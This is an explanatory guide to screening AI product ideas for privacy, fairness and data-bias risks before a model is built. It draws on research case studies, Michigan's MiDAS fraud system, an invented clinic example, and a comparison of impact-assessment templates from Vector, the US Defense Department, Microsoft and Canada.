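# Screening an AI idea for privacy, fairness and data bias before building a model

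## What concept-stage screening is and why it comes before the model

Concept-stage screening is a short, structured review of an AI idea before anyone builds the system. A team writes the idea down, works through a set of questions about the people it would affect and the data it would need, and then decides to go ahead, go ahead with conditions, or stop. Screening is part of responsible AI, the wider effort to find and reduce the harm that AI systems do to people, including privacy violations and unfair treatment.

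Here, a concept is a proposed AI product or use that exists only as a description. The concept stage is the time between having the idea and committing data, money or engineers to it. For example, a manager at a clinic where patients keep missing appointments might suggest a model to predict who will miss the next one. At this stage nobody has pulled any records or signed a contract with a supplier, so if the idea turns out to be bad, the clinic has lost only a few hours of discussion.

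Screening that idea could have one of three outcomes. "Go" means that the clinic starts work on the data. "Go with conditions" means that it may start if it accepts certain requirements, such as having receptionists use the prediction only to send an extra reminder and never to book a second patient into the same slot. "Stop" means that the clinic does not build the model. It may propose a different concept, or it may find that sending every patient a text message is enough.

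### What a screening looks for

A privacy risk is the chance that a system will collect, expose or infer personal information in ways people have not agreed to. Inference is the easiest to overlook. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a data science team at an American company that sold car dealers the details of people looking for a loan. US law barred the company from getting a person's exact credit score from a credit bureau without their explicit consent, so the team tried to predict the score's rough range from other details. Even without a data leak, such a prediction would give the company an estimate of information the borrower had not agreed to share.

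An unfair outcome leaves some people worse off than others without a good reason. Often the difference between them is a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as ethnicity, disability or sex on which unfair treatment is common or unlawful, but it can also be money. Passi and Barocas describe how US universities set financial aid by predicting how big a discount each applicant needs before enrolling. Even if every prediction is correct, poorer applicants can lose out, because a university may take a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's tuition and split it into four smaller ones for richer students who will pay the rest themselves.

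Data bias is a systematic gap between what the data record and the people or facts they should represent. Developers who want to predict crime often have only records of arrests, so they use arrests as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one. Arrests give a racially skewed picture of who commits crime, and a model trained on them reproduces the skew.

These systems affect borrowers, applicants and people under arrest, who neither buy nor use them. Such people are usually called impacted individuals, and a team that thinks only about its customers will tend to miss them.

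Screening is easy to confuse with impact assessments and dataset documentation. An impact assessment is a longer written analysis of how a system may affect people, often required by law or company rules. A privacy impact assessment covers only personal data, and EU law calls its version a data protection impact assessment. Organisations write some impact assessments early and others when the system is already running. A screening is much shorter and ends in a decision, which may well be to go ahead on condition that the team completes a full impact assessment. Dataset documentation includes datasheets, which explain why and how somebody made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it, and healthsheets, which adapt the datasheet questionnaire to health data. Both describe data that exist or that somebody plans to collect, whereas a screening can conclude that nobody should collect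 the data.

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, a set of discussion questions for public agencies, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) found that most responsible AI toolkits are written as if the decision to build has already been made.

### Harms that come from the question

The main argument for reviewing an idea this early is that some harms enter when people decide what the model should predict, and later work on the model does not remove them. This step is called problem formulation, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. For example, a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people. No database records creditworthiness directly, so the bank predicts the probability that a borrower will miss a payment. Missed payments become the target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict.

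Passi and Barocas give three ways in which the choice of target can make a model unfair. The target may correlate with a sensitive attribute, so that using it favours one group even when another target would have served the business equally well. The records may measure the target less accurately for some groups, as happens with arrest records. Or the target may be harder to predict for some groups from the available data, so those groups get more of the errors.

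Of these problems, inaccurate records are the hardest to fix later. Developers test a model on records held back from training, which usually come from the same source as the rest. If the arrest records overstate crime in one group, the test records do too, and the model scores well for repeating the mistake. A fairness check that relies on the same records may also miss the problem. In *Making the Right Thing*, a study of how teams choose among AI ideas, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) warn that technical "de-biasing" can even amplify the bias it is supposed to remove.

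The car-loan project shows how a team can end up with a target without really choosing it. One of the two researchers worked in the company's data science group for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than fifty interviews. The company, which they call CarCorp, wanted to send dealers better "leads", meaning people who needed a car and a loan. Its staff came to define a good lead as someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers differed in whom they accepted, the team first planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team used credit scores instead, which it had as rough ranges for about a tenth of the leads. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, and the task became predicting whether each person's score was above or below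 500. The models did little better than chance at best, and the company halted the project.

Each of these decisions was a reasonable response to a shortage of data, and together they changed who would get a chance of a loan. The matching plan gave almost everyone some prospect of reaching a dealer, while the threshold would have left a person with a score of 480 with none, even if dealers had lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have copied any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions, which a flat threshold might have reduced. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version. This was one project at one company, and it ended before the model could hurt anyone, so it is good evidence of how targets come about but no evidence of the harm they do.

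The second argument for an early review is that teams find it harder to change course later. Kawakami and colleagues observe that teams commonly don't discuss technical limits, such as poor data, until people have invested in an idea and become reluctant to consider others. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 774 AI cases for gaps between how well a system could realistically perform and how well the task required it to perform. They describe such gaps as particularly hard to address once development is under way.

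The research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that, through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams in charge. Writers on the subject often say instead that about 85 percent of AI projects fail. Jung and colleagues repeat that figure, and one of the sources they cite for it is an article about Gartner's forecast. The forecast was about errors and was not based on a count of failed projects, and the case for early review does not depend on it.

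### Michigan's fraud detection system

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefit. The agency had strong reasons to want it. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). It also wanted to replace a 30-year-old mainframe and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff (Charette, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*). From 2011 onwards it aimed to have the software decide as many parts of the claims process as possible (Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

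MiDAS ran on fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. Kawakami and colleagues call it "AI-based", but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When the wages an employer had reported didn't match the benefits a person had claimed, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14. If they didn't answer, the rules required a finding that they had intentionally given false information. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine intent.

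The agency wanted to detect deliberate deception, since an honest mistake is not fraud. It had no measure of intent, so it used a mismatch followed by silence or a wrongly ticked box as a proxy. Silence was a poor proxy because people could fail to reply for innocent reasons. The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), describes the case of Teddy Broe, who explained that the agency had written to an online account he no longer opened because his benefits had ended. The agency charged him more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and intercepted his tax refunds before it reversed its decision and returned the money.

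Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from a first review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) from Michigan's Talent Investment Agency, covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of these by itself, and the state reversed 85 percent of them. Both percentages are shares of the accusations reviewed. Neither is a false positive rate, the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged, which cannot be calculated from a review of accused people only.

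In most of the reversed cases, the agency found that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So the software had often detected a real discrepancy. A more accurate mismatch detector would still have led to accusations against the same people, because the error was treating a mismatch as fraud.

The agency's own consultant had recommended that an examiner check each decision, but the state's figures suggest that this would have helped only in part. In the other 22,589 cases, the computer opened the file and then passed it to an investigator, and the state still reversed 44 percent. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the court also found that staff applied the same logic trees as the software, and a person who must treat silence as guilt will reach much the same result as a machine.

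The agency had spent 26 months and more than $44 million on MiDAS and was slow to give it up. Charette reports that it defended the system against internal warnings while 64 percent of fraud claims were under review or being overturned on appeal. Revenue may have been a stronger motive than the money already spent, since fines and recovered payments had raised the agency's takings from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By then, Carr writes, some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused.

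Reviewers screening the idea in 2011 could have asked what in the agency's data would distinguish a lie from a mistake. The agency could have answered without a model or test data, because it wrote the rules itself. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches found by a computer, the sort of condition a screening might have set at the start. A review limited to whether the plan was lawful might have let it through. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law. Even after a screening, an agency under that much financial pressure could have approved the idea anyway.

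### The objection that the answers are guesses

At the concept stage, nobody knows how accurate the model will be, which records will be usable or how staff will behave once they have it. Jung and colleagues, who favour early review, concede that teams struggle to foresee what errors an AI system will make, and that its harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on the social setting where it is used. Some useful checks also can't be done yet because they need data and trained models. For example, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* suggests testing several possible targets for bias and using the results to inform the choice. A review based on guesses can stop an idea that would have helped people, or give the owners of a bad idea a favourable review to cite later.

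The CarCorp case strengthens the objection. A screening in the project's first weeks would have examined the plan to match people with dealers, before the 500 threshold existed. The team would then have carried that approval over to a quite different idea.

The usual reply is to repeat the screening as facts arrive. At CarCorp, the team changed its target, and then changed the meaning of a good lead from "some dealer would accept this person" to "this person scores above 500". Either change should prompt another screening, as should a new source of data, a new use for the output or the first real measurements of performance. The first "go" then covers only the next piece of work. The invented clinic, for example, might get permission only to look at its existing appointment records.

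By the second screening, the team will be more reluctant to drop the idea because it has already put in work. The best protection is to write down at the first screening which findings would end the project. The clinic could decide in advance to give up on the model if it cannot tell from its records which patients failed to come and which had their appointments moved by the clinic.

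## Describing the idea in enough detail to question it

People often describe an idea for an AI system in a single line, such as "use AI to predict who will miss an appointment". Reviewers can't judge the idea from that line because it fits many systems. A receptionist might phone the patients the model picks out, or might give their slots to someone else. The model might need only past attendance, or it might need the whole medical record.

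*Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital research team looking for uses of AI in intensive care. The clinicians liked the idea of a ranked list of patients to visit on their rounds, but nobody had settled what the ranking meant. It could put the sickest patients first, or the patients for whom it was least obvious what to do. When the team worked through the details, it found that it needed two yes-or-no predictions for each patient, one about sickness and one about uncertainty. The team then discussed how accurate the predictions had to be, when staff should see them, what harm an error could do and whether the data could be trusted.

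When Jung and colleagues tested ways of choosing among AI ideas, people also struggled to rate vague ones, and wanted to know what the system did, what it depended on and whom it involved. The researchers therefore created the Concept Card, a one-page form that somebody fills in before the meeting. It holds what they considered the minimum information for rating an idea, and professionals who tried it found it unexpectedly useful. The title and a short description go at the top, above three columns for the people involved, the system and the data.

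### The clinic's card

The clinic from the previous section is the example throughout, and all its figures are invented. It has 120,000 appointments a year, and patients miss 21,600 of them (18%). Patients who need an interpreter have 7,200 appointments and miss 1,800 (25%). Patients who need wheelchair transport have 600 and miss 150 (25%).

The table compares a hasty first draft of the clinic's card with a version detailed enough for reviewers to question. The last three rows are additions to the form that Jung and colleagues designed.

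| Field | Hasty draft | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI for no-shows | Forecasting missed appointments |
| Description | Uses AI to make the clinic more efficient | Flags upcoming appointments that patients are likely to miss, so that fewer slots go to waste |
| Payer | The clinic | The clinic |
| End user | Staff | Receptionists |
| Servicing party | IT | Undecided: the clinic's own analysts or an outside supplier |
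| Impacted individuals | Patients | Flagged patients, including those who need an interpreter or wheelchair transport; anyone sharing a slot with them; clinicians whose sessions overrun |
| What the system does | Helps reception | Shows a flag beside an appointment in the booking system |
| What it infers | Reduces missed appointments | Whether the patient will miss the appointment |
| Data | Patient data | Past attendance, age, sex, postcode, language, diagnosis codes, replies to text reminders |
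| Target | (blank) | The patient neither came nor cancelled, when the clinic had done nothing beyond its usual text reminder |
| Action on the prediction | (blank) | Either double-book the flagged patient's slot, or telephone the patient and offer transport |
| Unintended uses | (blank) | Dropping patients whom the model often flags; giving them worse slots |

"Undecided" is an acceptable entry. Reviewers can turn it into a condition, for example that the clinic checks with them again before it sends records to a supplier, whereas a confident guess would give them nothing to act on.

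### The people

Jung and colleagues use a separate row for each of four groups: the payer, who funds the service; the end user, who regularly works with it; the servicing party, who distributes and manages it; and impacted individuals. With Google Search, advertisers pay, people looking for information are the end users, and website owners are affected by how their sites rank. Separate rows make it easier to see when one party benefits and another takes the risk.

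The row for impacted individuals is easy to leave empty. Jung and colleagues wrote six example cards for their study, and three list nobody there. One of these, for a system that grades high-school essays, leaves out the students whose marks depend on it. Another card, for a system that watches exams for signs of cheating, lists students as the end users, although the proctor receives the flags. Researchers in responsible AI made these mistakes, so a busy clinic is likely to make them too.

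The word "patients" in the hasty draft is correct but too broad to be much use. Patients who need wheelchair transport account for one appointment in 200, so they could fare very badly without noticeably changing the clinic's overall figures. The word also covers people with opposite interests. Under double-booking, a flagged patient who turns up has to share a slot with a second patient, whom the model may never have flagged.

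### What the system does, infers and needs

These rows come from Do-Reason-Know, a worksheet by Yildirim and colleagues. "Do" is what people see, "reason" is the inference behind it, and "know" is the data. The intensive care team designed the worksheet because its members kept imagining every prediction as an alert, and clinicians already get too many alerts. Writing the inference in its own box let them keep a prediction while they looked for a better way to deliver it.

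People tend to write business aims in the inference row. On one example card, for a system that evaluates teachers, the entry is about standardising evaluations and helping school districts lay off under-performing staff, but it leaves out what the system would conclude about a teacher and from what information. A quick test is to start the entry with a verb for something AI can do. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) lists eight: act, compare, detect, discover, estimate, forecast, generate and identify. "Reduces missed appointments" fails the test because the model forecasts missed appointments, and any reduction depends on what the clinic does next.

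The aim still belongs on the card, in the description. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter form with separate entries for "purpose" and "capability". In its example, the purpose is to track attendance at a school, and the capability is to identify students' faces and match them with a database. Many people who accept the purpose would object to the capability.

The data row most needs to be specific. "Patient data" is too vague for reviewers to question. With the seven fields named, they can ask why a forecast of attendance needs diagnosis codes, or whether "language" will act as a label for patients who need an interpreter. It also matters when each field becomes available. A reply to a text reminder exists only after the reminder has gone out, and if that happens the day before the appointment, it is probably too late to offer the slot to anyone else.

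Naming a specific data field can also remind someone of a problem with it. The intensive care team was considering a model to predict which patients could come off a ventilator, and one possible input was the Riker score, a number that nurses record for how sedated a patient is. The clinicians then explained that the recorded scores did not always match the patient's real state. Nobody had corrected them because doctors looked at the patient before deciding anything. Yildirim and colleagues had found no mention of the problem in the medical literature. This is one team's account of its own project, but the clinicians probably wouldn't have raised the problem if the idea had only mentioned "patient data".

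A list also makes gaps visible. In a study reported by Medical Economics (2025), the strongest predictor of a missed visit was the number of days between booking and appointment. The clinic's list misses this because every item on it describes the patient. The wait is much less intrusive than a diagnosis code, and the clinic can change it, unlike a patient's age. If long waits turn out to be the main cause of missed visits, the clinic may do better to shorten the waits and drop the model.

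### The target

The card has a question about what the system infers but none about which recorded quantity stands for it. "Missed" appointments could be only those where the patient neither came nor cancelled, or they could also include those the patient cancelled that morning or the clinic moved.

CarCorp was not alone in changing its target along the way. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health and education, who built targets from whatever data they had. One who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to measurements already in the data. The switch was tolerable because the project only had to demonstrate a method. Several interviewees had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance but were more flexible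 about whether the target still meant what they wanted it to mean. Under similar pressure to predict well, the clinic's analysts might count late cancellations as "missed" because the combined target is easier to predict, even though a patient who cancels gives the clinic a chance to fill the slot.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends formulating the problem with stakeholders before looking at any data. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that such top-down planning suits data science, where people must reuse records made for other purposes and sometimes find good solutions by tinkering. A written target is useful either way. Analysts can still change it, but they have to revise it explicitly and screen the idea again.

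The definition of the target should also include what the clinic was doing to prevent missed appointments when the records were made. Suppose receptionists already telephone patients they are worried about. If 40 of every 100 patients they call would have missed their appointments, and the calls bring in 30 of those 40, the records show only 10 missed appointments. A model trained on those records rates the whole group as low-risk, and a clinic that relied on it would stop calling the people the calls had helped.

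Zhang and Coston (2026) call this problem decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* In their notation, X is what the clinic knows about a patient, Y is 1 if the patient missed the appointment, and T is 1 if somebody phoned the patient. Y and T are otherwise 0. Y(0) is the value Y would have had without a call. The clinic wants E[Y(0) | X], the chance that a patient with those characteristics misses the appointment if nobody calls. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the chance of a missed appointment given how the receptionists actually chose whom to call.

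One remedy is to train only on appointments where nobody called, which gives E[Y | X, T = 0]. This equals the quantity the clinic wants under two conditions. Among patients with the same X, the decision to call must have been unrelated to how likely they were to miss the appointment, and some patients with each value of X must have gone without a call. The first condition fails if a receptionist called patients because they sounded reluctant on the phone, since the records don't include reluctance. The remedy also requires a record of who got a call, which is missing from the clinic's list of data.

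Teams that ask an AI model to write the prediction code need these entries just as much. Zhang and Coston gave such requests to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the request left out how past decisions had affected the outcomes, the five newest models produced code that estimated the right quantity in only 3 of 150 healthcare responses. In another 60, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct for it. When the request described the practical setting in plain language, 448 of 450 responses across healthcare, child welfare and employment were right. The study covered only this kind of mistake and did not test whether the data suited the purpose.

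### The action

A description of "what the system does" covers the flag on the receptionist's screen but not what the receptionist does about it, which causes most of the good or harm to patients. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, deployed models can be unfair because their predictions feed into institutional decisions that nobody included when formulating the problem.

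The clinic has two proposals for patients flagged as likely to miss an appointment. It could double-book their slots, or telephone them and offer transport. The same model could serve both, with the same error rate, but its errors would have different effects. When the model wrongly flags a patient, double-booking brings two people to one slot, while telephoning only means an unnecessary call. Even patients who need an interpreter keep three appointments in four, so flagged patients will often turn up. Reviewers should decide on the two actions separately, since they may well approve one and stop the other.

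Calling is a realistic option. Researchers at MetroHealth, an American health system, used a model of this kind to choose whom to telephone because staff could not call everyone, according to Case Western Reserve University. The intensive care team also found that a less drastic action could make an idea workable. It had considered ordering antibiotics automatically before doctors asked for them, but worried about waste when the forecast was wrong. One alternative was to show pharmacists the forecast so that they knew what to expect.

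Staff may need different data to act on a forecast than the model needs to make it. To offer suitable transport, the clinic must know the patient's address and whether the patient uses a wheelchair, and a postcode gives neither. The caller needs to know the patient's language even if the model never uses it. The card should therefore mark which fields are for the forecast and which are for the staff who respond to it.

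### Unintended uses

Jung and colleagues ask people to rate how easily bad actors could misuse a system, but their card has no space to describe the misuse. People tend to skip the subject unless prompted. Herdel and colleagues cite a study of 32,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, which found that the sections on intended uses and on bias, risks and limitations were filled in on only 17 to 23% of cards.

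*PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Privy, a privacy worksheet designed for people without privacy training and later tested in an experiment. Its steps follow a useful order. The team first describes the product, its purpose and its data. Next it lists intended and unintended uses, and who would benefit from or exploit each one. Then it writes down what the AI must be able to do and what data or infrastructure that requires. One version of the tool has a built-in language model that suggests both high-stakes and low-stakes examples. It is worth including both when working on paper, because small abuses are easy to forget.

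For the clinic, the intended use might be that a receptionist telephones flagged patients to offer them a lift, which benefits the patients. A low-stakes misuse would be a receptionist keeping the popular early slots for patients without flags. A high-stakes misuse would be a manager using a year of flags to decide which patients to drop from the clinic's list.

The last step shows that these uses need different data. Telephoning patients needs a flag only until the appointment has taken place, while dropping patients needs a stored history of each person's flags. The clinic can block the worst misuse by deleting each flag after the appointment, and it can write that into the card before any flags exist. Similarly, in a trial of an early version of Privy, one product manager did not realise how much sensitive data a customer-service system needed until reaching the list of requirements.

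## Choosing a checklist, a template or a scored questionnaire

Once the clinic has its idea on a card, it can test the idea with existing questions instead of writing its own. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 38 AI impact assessment methods that existed by 2021. A team can finish the shortest forms in one meeting, while the longest have more than a hundred questions.

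These four screening forms differ in format. The *Principles in Action Playbook* from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, includes a short worksheet for the ideas stage. Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI) contains the US Defense Department's questions for each stage of a project. Teams fill in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) mostly with prose. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that converts the answers into a score.

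| | Vector worksheet | Defense Department toolkit, ideation stage | Microsoft template | Canada's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 25 questions | 21 numbered items, many in several parts | 17 pages; eight questions repeat for each intended use | 106 questions: 65 on risk, 41 on mitigation |
| Who fills it in | The product team | Project staff, in contact with the official who authorises the system | A team with mixed expertise; named reviewers approve it | A team with mixed expertise, advised by legal and privacy staff |
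| Time (estimated from length and instructions) | One meeting | Several meetings | Several meetings | Several meetings, plus time to gather documents; completed twice |
| Result | Written answers | A list of concerns ranked by priority, and a file of answers | A description of harms and first ideas for reducing them, with a sign-off table | A score, an impact level and the requirements for that level |
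| Privacy | One mention, in a question about laws | Four prompts, mostly about where and how to handle data | One line that refers to Microsoft's own privacy standard | Use of personal data, effects on privacy, safeguards |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups; one open question about bias and discrimination | One question about errors for "imbalanced groups" | Three tables, filled in by demographic group | Effects on equality and on disabled people; use of protected characteristics |
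| Data bias | How the team obtained its data | No direct question | Whether existing data are sufficient and suitable | Steps to reduce bias and make the data representative |

Canada's questionnaire covers privacy, fairness and data bias most fully, but it is also the longest. A team that picks one of the others will have to add questions. It can take some from forms on a single subject, such as the Privy worksheet for privacy and the AI Fairness Checklist for fairness. The Situate AI Guidebook has questions for the meeting itself.

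### A worksheet and a list of questions

Of the four, the Vector worksheet is the most likely to lead a team to decide against building a model. The team starts from a human need, lists the evidence that the problem exists, and only then considers AI. A chart lists reasons to avoid AI, such as people wanting to do the task without help or a fixed rule being good enough. The clinic can check for a fixed rule straight away. If phoning everyone who missed their previous appointment would reach most of the patients a model would identify, the clinic may not need the model.

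The worksheet is weaker on data. Its question "How did you obtain your data?" is worded for a team that already has some. The full playbook, Vector Institute's *Principles in Action*, has more searching questions, but they come in the development stage, after the team has decided to go ahead. They cover how closely the data represent the team's users, whether the source has known biases, and whether the team has removed identifying information.

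Most of those questions are just as useful earlier. One is whether a team that cannot find representative data would be comfortable releasing the product only to the groups its data do cover, provided that this doesn't discriminate against a protected group. The clinic may face that choice over the few patients who need wheelchair transport, but leaving them out of the telephone calls would deny a lift to the people most likely to need one.

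Ideation is the second stage in the Defense Department's toolkit and builds on work from the first. The team turns its aims into technical requirements, assesses the risks, and writes "statements of concern" of one or two sentences, each with an estimate of likelihood and impact. It then prioritizes each concern, proposes ways to reduce it, and tracks it for the rest of the project. A clinic could use this part unchanged. It might write, "Patients who need an interpreter may end up in double-booked slots more often than others. The likelihood is high and the impact is moderate."

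Several other questions make sense only for a system that exists, such as what steps the team has taken to keep error rates consistent for imbalanced groups and how it carried out sensitivity testing. At the concept stage, the team can only answer that it has not done this work yet. Reviewers can turn that answer into a condition, such as testing the model separately on patients who need an interpreter before any receptionist sees a flag.

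The privacy prompts cover the limits on the project's data, whether the project needs the cloud, what kind of computer platform is needed for data of that sensitivity, and the risks of aggregation. Aggregation is the most relevant to the clinic, since a postcode, a language and a diagnosis code can together identify one person even if none of them would alone. The clinic can skip some of the rest, such as the question about treaties and allied nations.

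### Microsoft's template

Microsoft wrote its template for its own staff. The company's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* requires each team to complete the assessment early, typically while it is still defining the product's vision and requirements. Designated reviewers must review and approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, and also when it adds an intended use or moves to a new release stage.

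This rule comes closest of the four forms to concept-stage screening, because people outside the team have to agree before anyone builds. But the sign-off table has no box for rejecting the idea, so a team that adopts the template for screening should add one.

The team first describes the system and its intended uses. For each use, it explains how the system would solve the problem, lists the people affected and the benefits and harms to each, and fills in the fairness tables. It then considers failures, misuse and data, and summarizes all the harms. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) advises holding at least one session for each group activity, with people of different expertise. It also advises teams to treat different purposes as separate uses, so the clinic would answer one set of questions about double-booking and another about telephoning.

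The fairness tables cover three kinds of harm: worse service for some groups, unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, and outputs that stereotype or erase people. Microsoft's list for allocation includes healthcare, and double-booking would clearly count because it affects who gets a full appointment.

The guide's running example is an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The guide warns that people on low incomes may have a history of short stays for financial reasons. The model would then predict short stays for them even when their health needs are severe. This is data bias, because past length of stay is a poor proxy for how long someone needs to stay. A team might notice this bias while filling in the fairness tables, but the template's data section would not prompt them to look for it, because it covers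 only what data the system needs and whether existing data are sufficient and suitable.

The template has one line on privacy, about complying with Microsoft's privacy standard, and the guide refers staff to that standard. This may be enough inside the company, but a clinic that downloads the template doesn't get the standard's rules with it. The clinic also lacks Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which receives reports of sensitive uses, so it has to supply its own privacy questions and reviewers.

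### How a New Zealand team filled it in

In 2024, staff at Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, used Microsoft's template for GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that answered questions about public services. New Zealand later released the completed assessment, partly redacted, under its Official Information Act. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* (Whitman, Atkinson and Garland) lists two reviewers, the agency's head of AI and its senior lawyer, who was also the privacy officer. The schedule was tight, with planning in July and design, development and testing all in August, for a demonstration on 11 September.

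The team answered "No" to all three of Microsoft's triggers for a sensitive use. One trigger is any use or misuse that could affect a person's access to things like credit, housing or social welfare, yet one of GovGPT's ready-made prompts was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?" The team reasoned that the chatbot would refer people to services, not advise them, and that users should check every answer against its source. This reasoning depends on users checking, and the team expected some answers to be wrong. By contrast, the fictional hospital team in Microsoft's guide judged all its uses sensitive and sent its system for further review.

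Some of the answers contradict each other. One answer states that there will be decisions about users, their families and their businesses, but the summary marks the goal for systems that inform such decisions as not applicable. The goal on disclosing that people are dealing with AI is marked as not applicable in one section and applicable in another. In the fairness table, a sentence about the languages on offer still has the word "INSERT" where the list should be.

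The summary is also thin. Microsoft asks teams to gather the harms from every section into it, but this one contains a single entry, about biased information. It omits the wrong or conflicting answers the authors foresaw earlier in the form, and the risk that users might trick the chatbot into producing harmful or false text. The agency decided a privacy impact assessment was unnecessary. The team planned to store no user data, clear sessions daily, and ask people not to enter personal details.

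The sign-off table is empty. The form also lists several features as already existing, which suggests that the team wrote at least part of the assessment after building had begun. Some of this may have an innocent explanation. The released copy may be a draft, or someone may have approved the project elsewhere. Officials also removed the main table of harms before release, so the team may have considered many more harms than the summary contains. Still, anyone who read the whole form would have noticed the contradictions. If the clinic uses a long template, it should assign one person to compare the sections with each other.

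### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The government publishes the assessment questionnaire under an open licence, so the clinic could use it voluntarily.

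The 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Data (55 points) and impact (52) make up nearly two-thirds of that, and the rest concerns the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The 41 mitigation questions are about consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and they add up to at most 77. If R is the raw score and M is the mitigation score, the current score follows from two rules:

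- If M is less than 80% of 77, which means 61 points or fewer, the current score is R.
- If M is 62 points or more, the current score is 0.85 × R.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs from 0 to 25%, Level II from 26 to 50%, Level III from 51 to 75% and Level IV from 76 to 100%. The table applies the rules to the clinic, using invented raw and mitigation scores.

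| Clinic's proposal | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone flagged patients and offer transport | 35 | 30 | 35 | 21% | I |
| Double-book, with few safeguards | 48 | 30 | 48 | 28% | II |
| Double-book, one point short of the threshold | 48 | 61 | 48 | 28% | II |
| Double-book, at the threshold | 48 | 62 | 48 × 0.85 = 40.8 | 24% | I |

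A single mitigation point moves double-booking from Level II to Level I, the same level as a telephone call. The deduction is the same whichever safeguards earn the points, so the clinic could reach the threshold largely through audit trails, consultation and privacy measures, and two patients would still turn up for one slot. The deduction can lower a project by only one level, though, and a project with the maximum raw score would still be at 85%, in Level IV.

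The level partly determines what the department must do next. The rules on peer review and human involvement change as the level rises, but other duties, such as testing the system and offering people a way to challenge a decision, apply at every level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helped staff prioritise claims show a raw score of 30 with no deduction, on an older version of the form. That put the system in Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to the public.

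An early score may therefore leave a project with too few checks. This is more likely because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For a mitigation question this is cautious, since the project gets no credit for a safeguard that may never exist. For a risk question, it scores an unknown risk as if it were low. Suppose the clinic's 48 points for double-booking left out unanswered questions worth up to 40 more, another invented figure. The true raw score could be anywhere from 48 to 88, or 28% to 52%, which spans Levels II and III. At the concept stage, a team should calculate both ends and give reviewers the range.

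The Canadian government deals with early uncertainty mainly by repeating the assessment. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the second result. They also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. They must consult lawyers even earlier, from the concept stage.

### Risk classes under the EU AI Act

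The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four risk categories: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. As Bogucka and colleagues explain, the specific use determines the category, and each category has its own legal requirements. A team can therefore classify an idea from a written description, before it has a model or any data. ExploreGen, the tool behind the short form in the previous section, can help with a first attempt. *RiskLens* (2026) describes how it generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the Act's categories.

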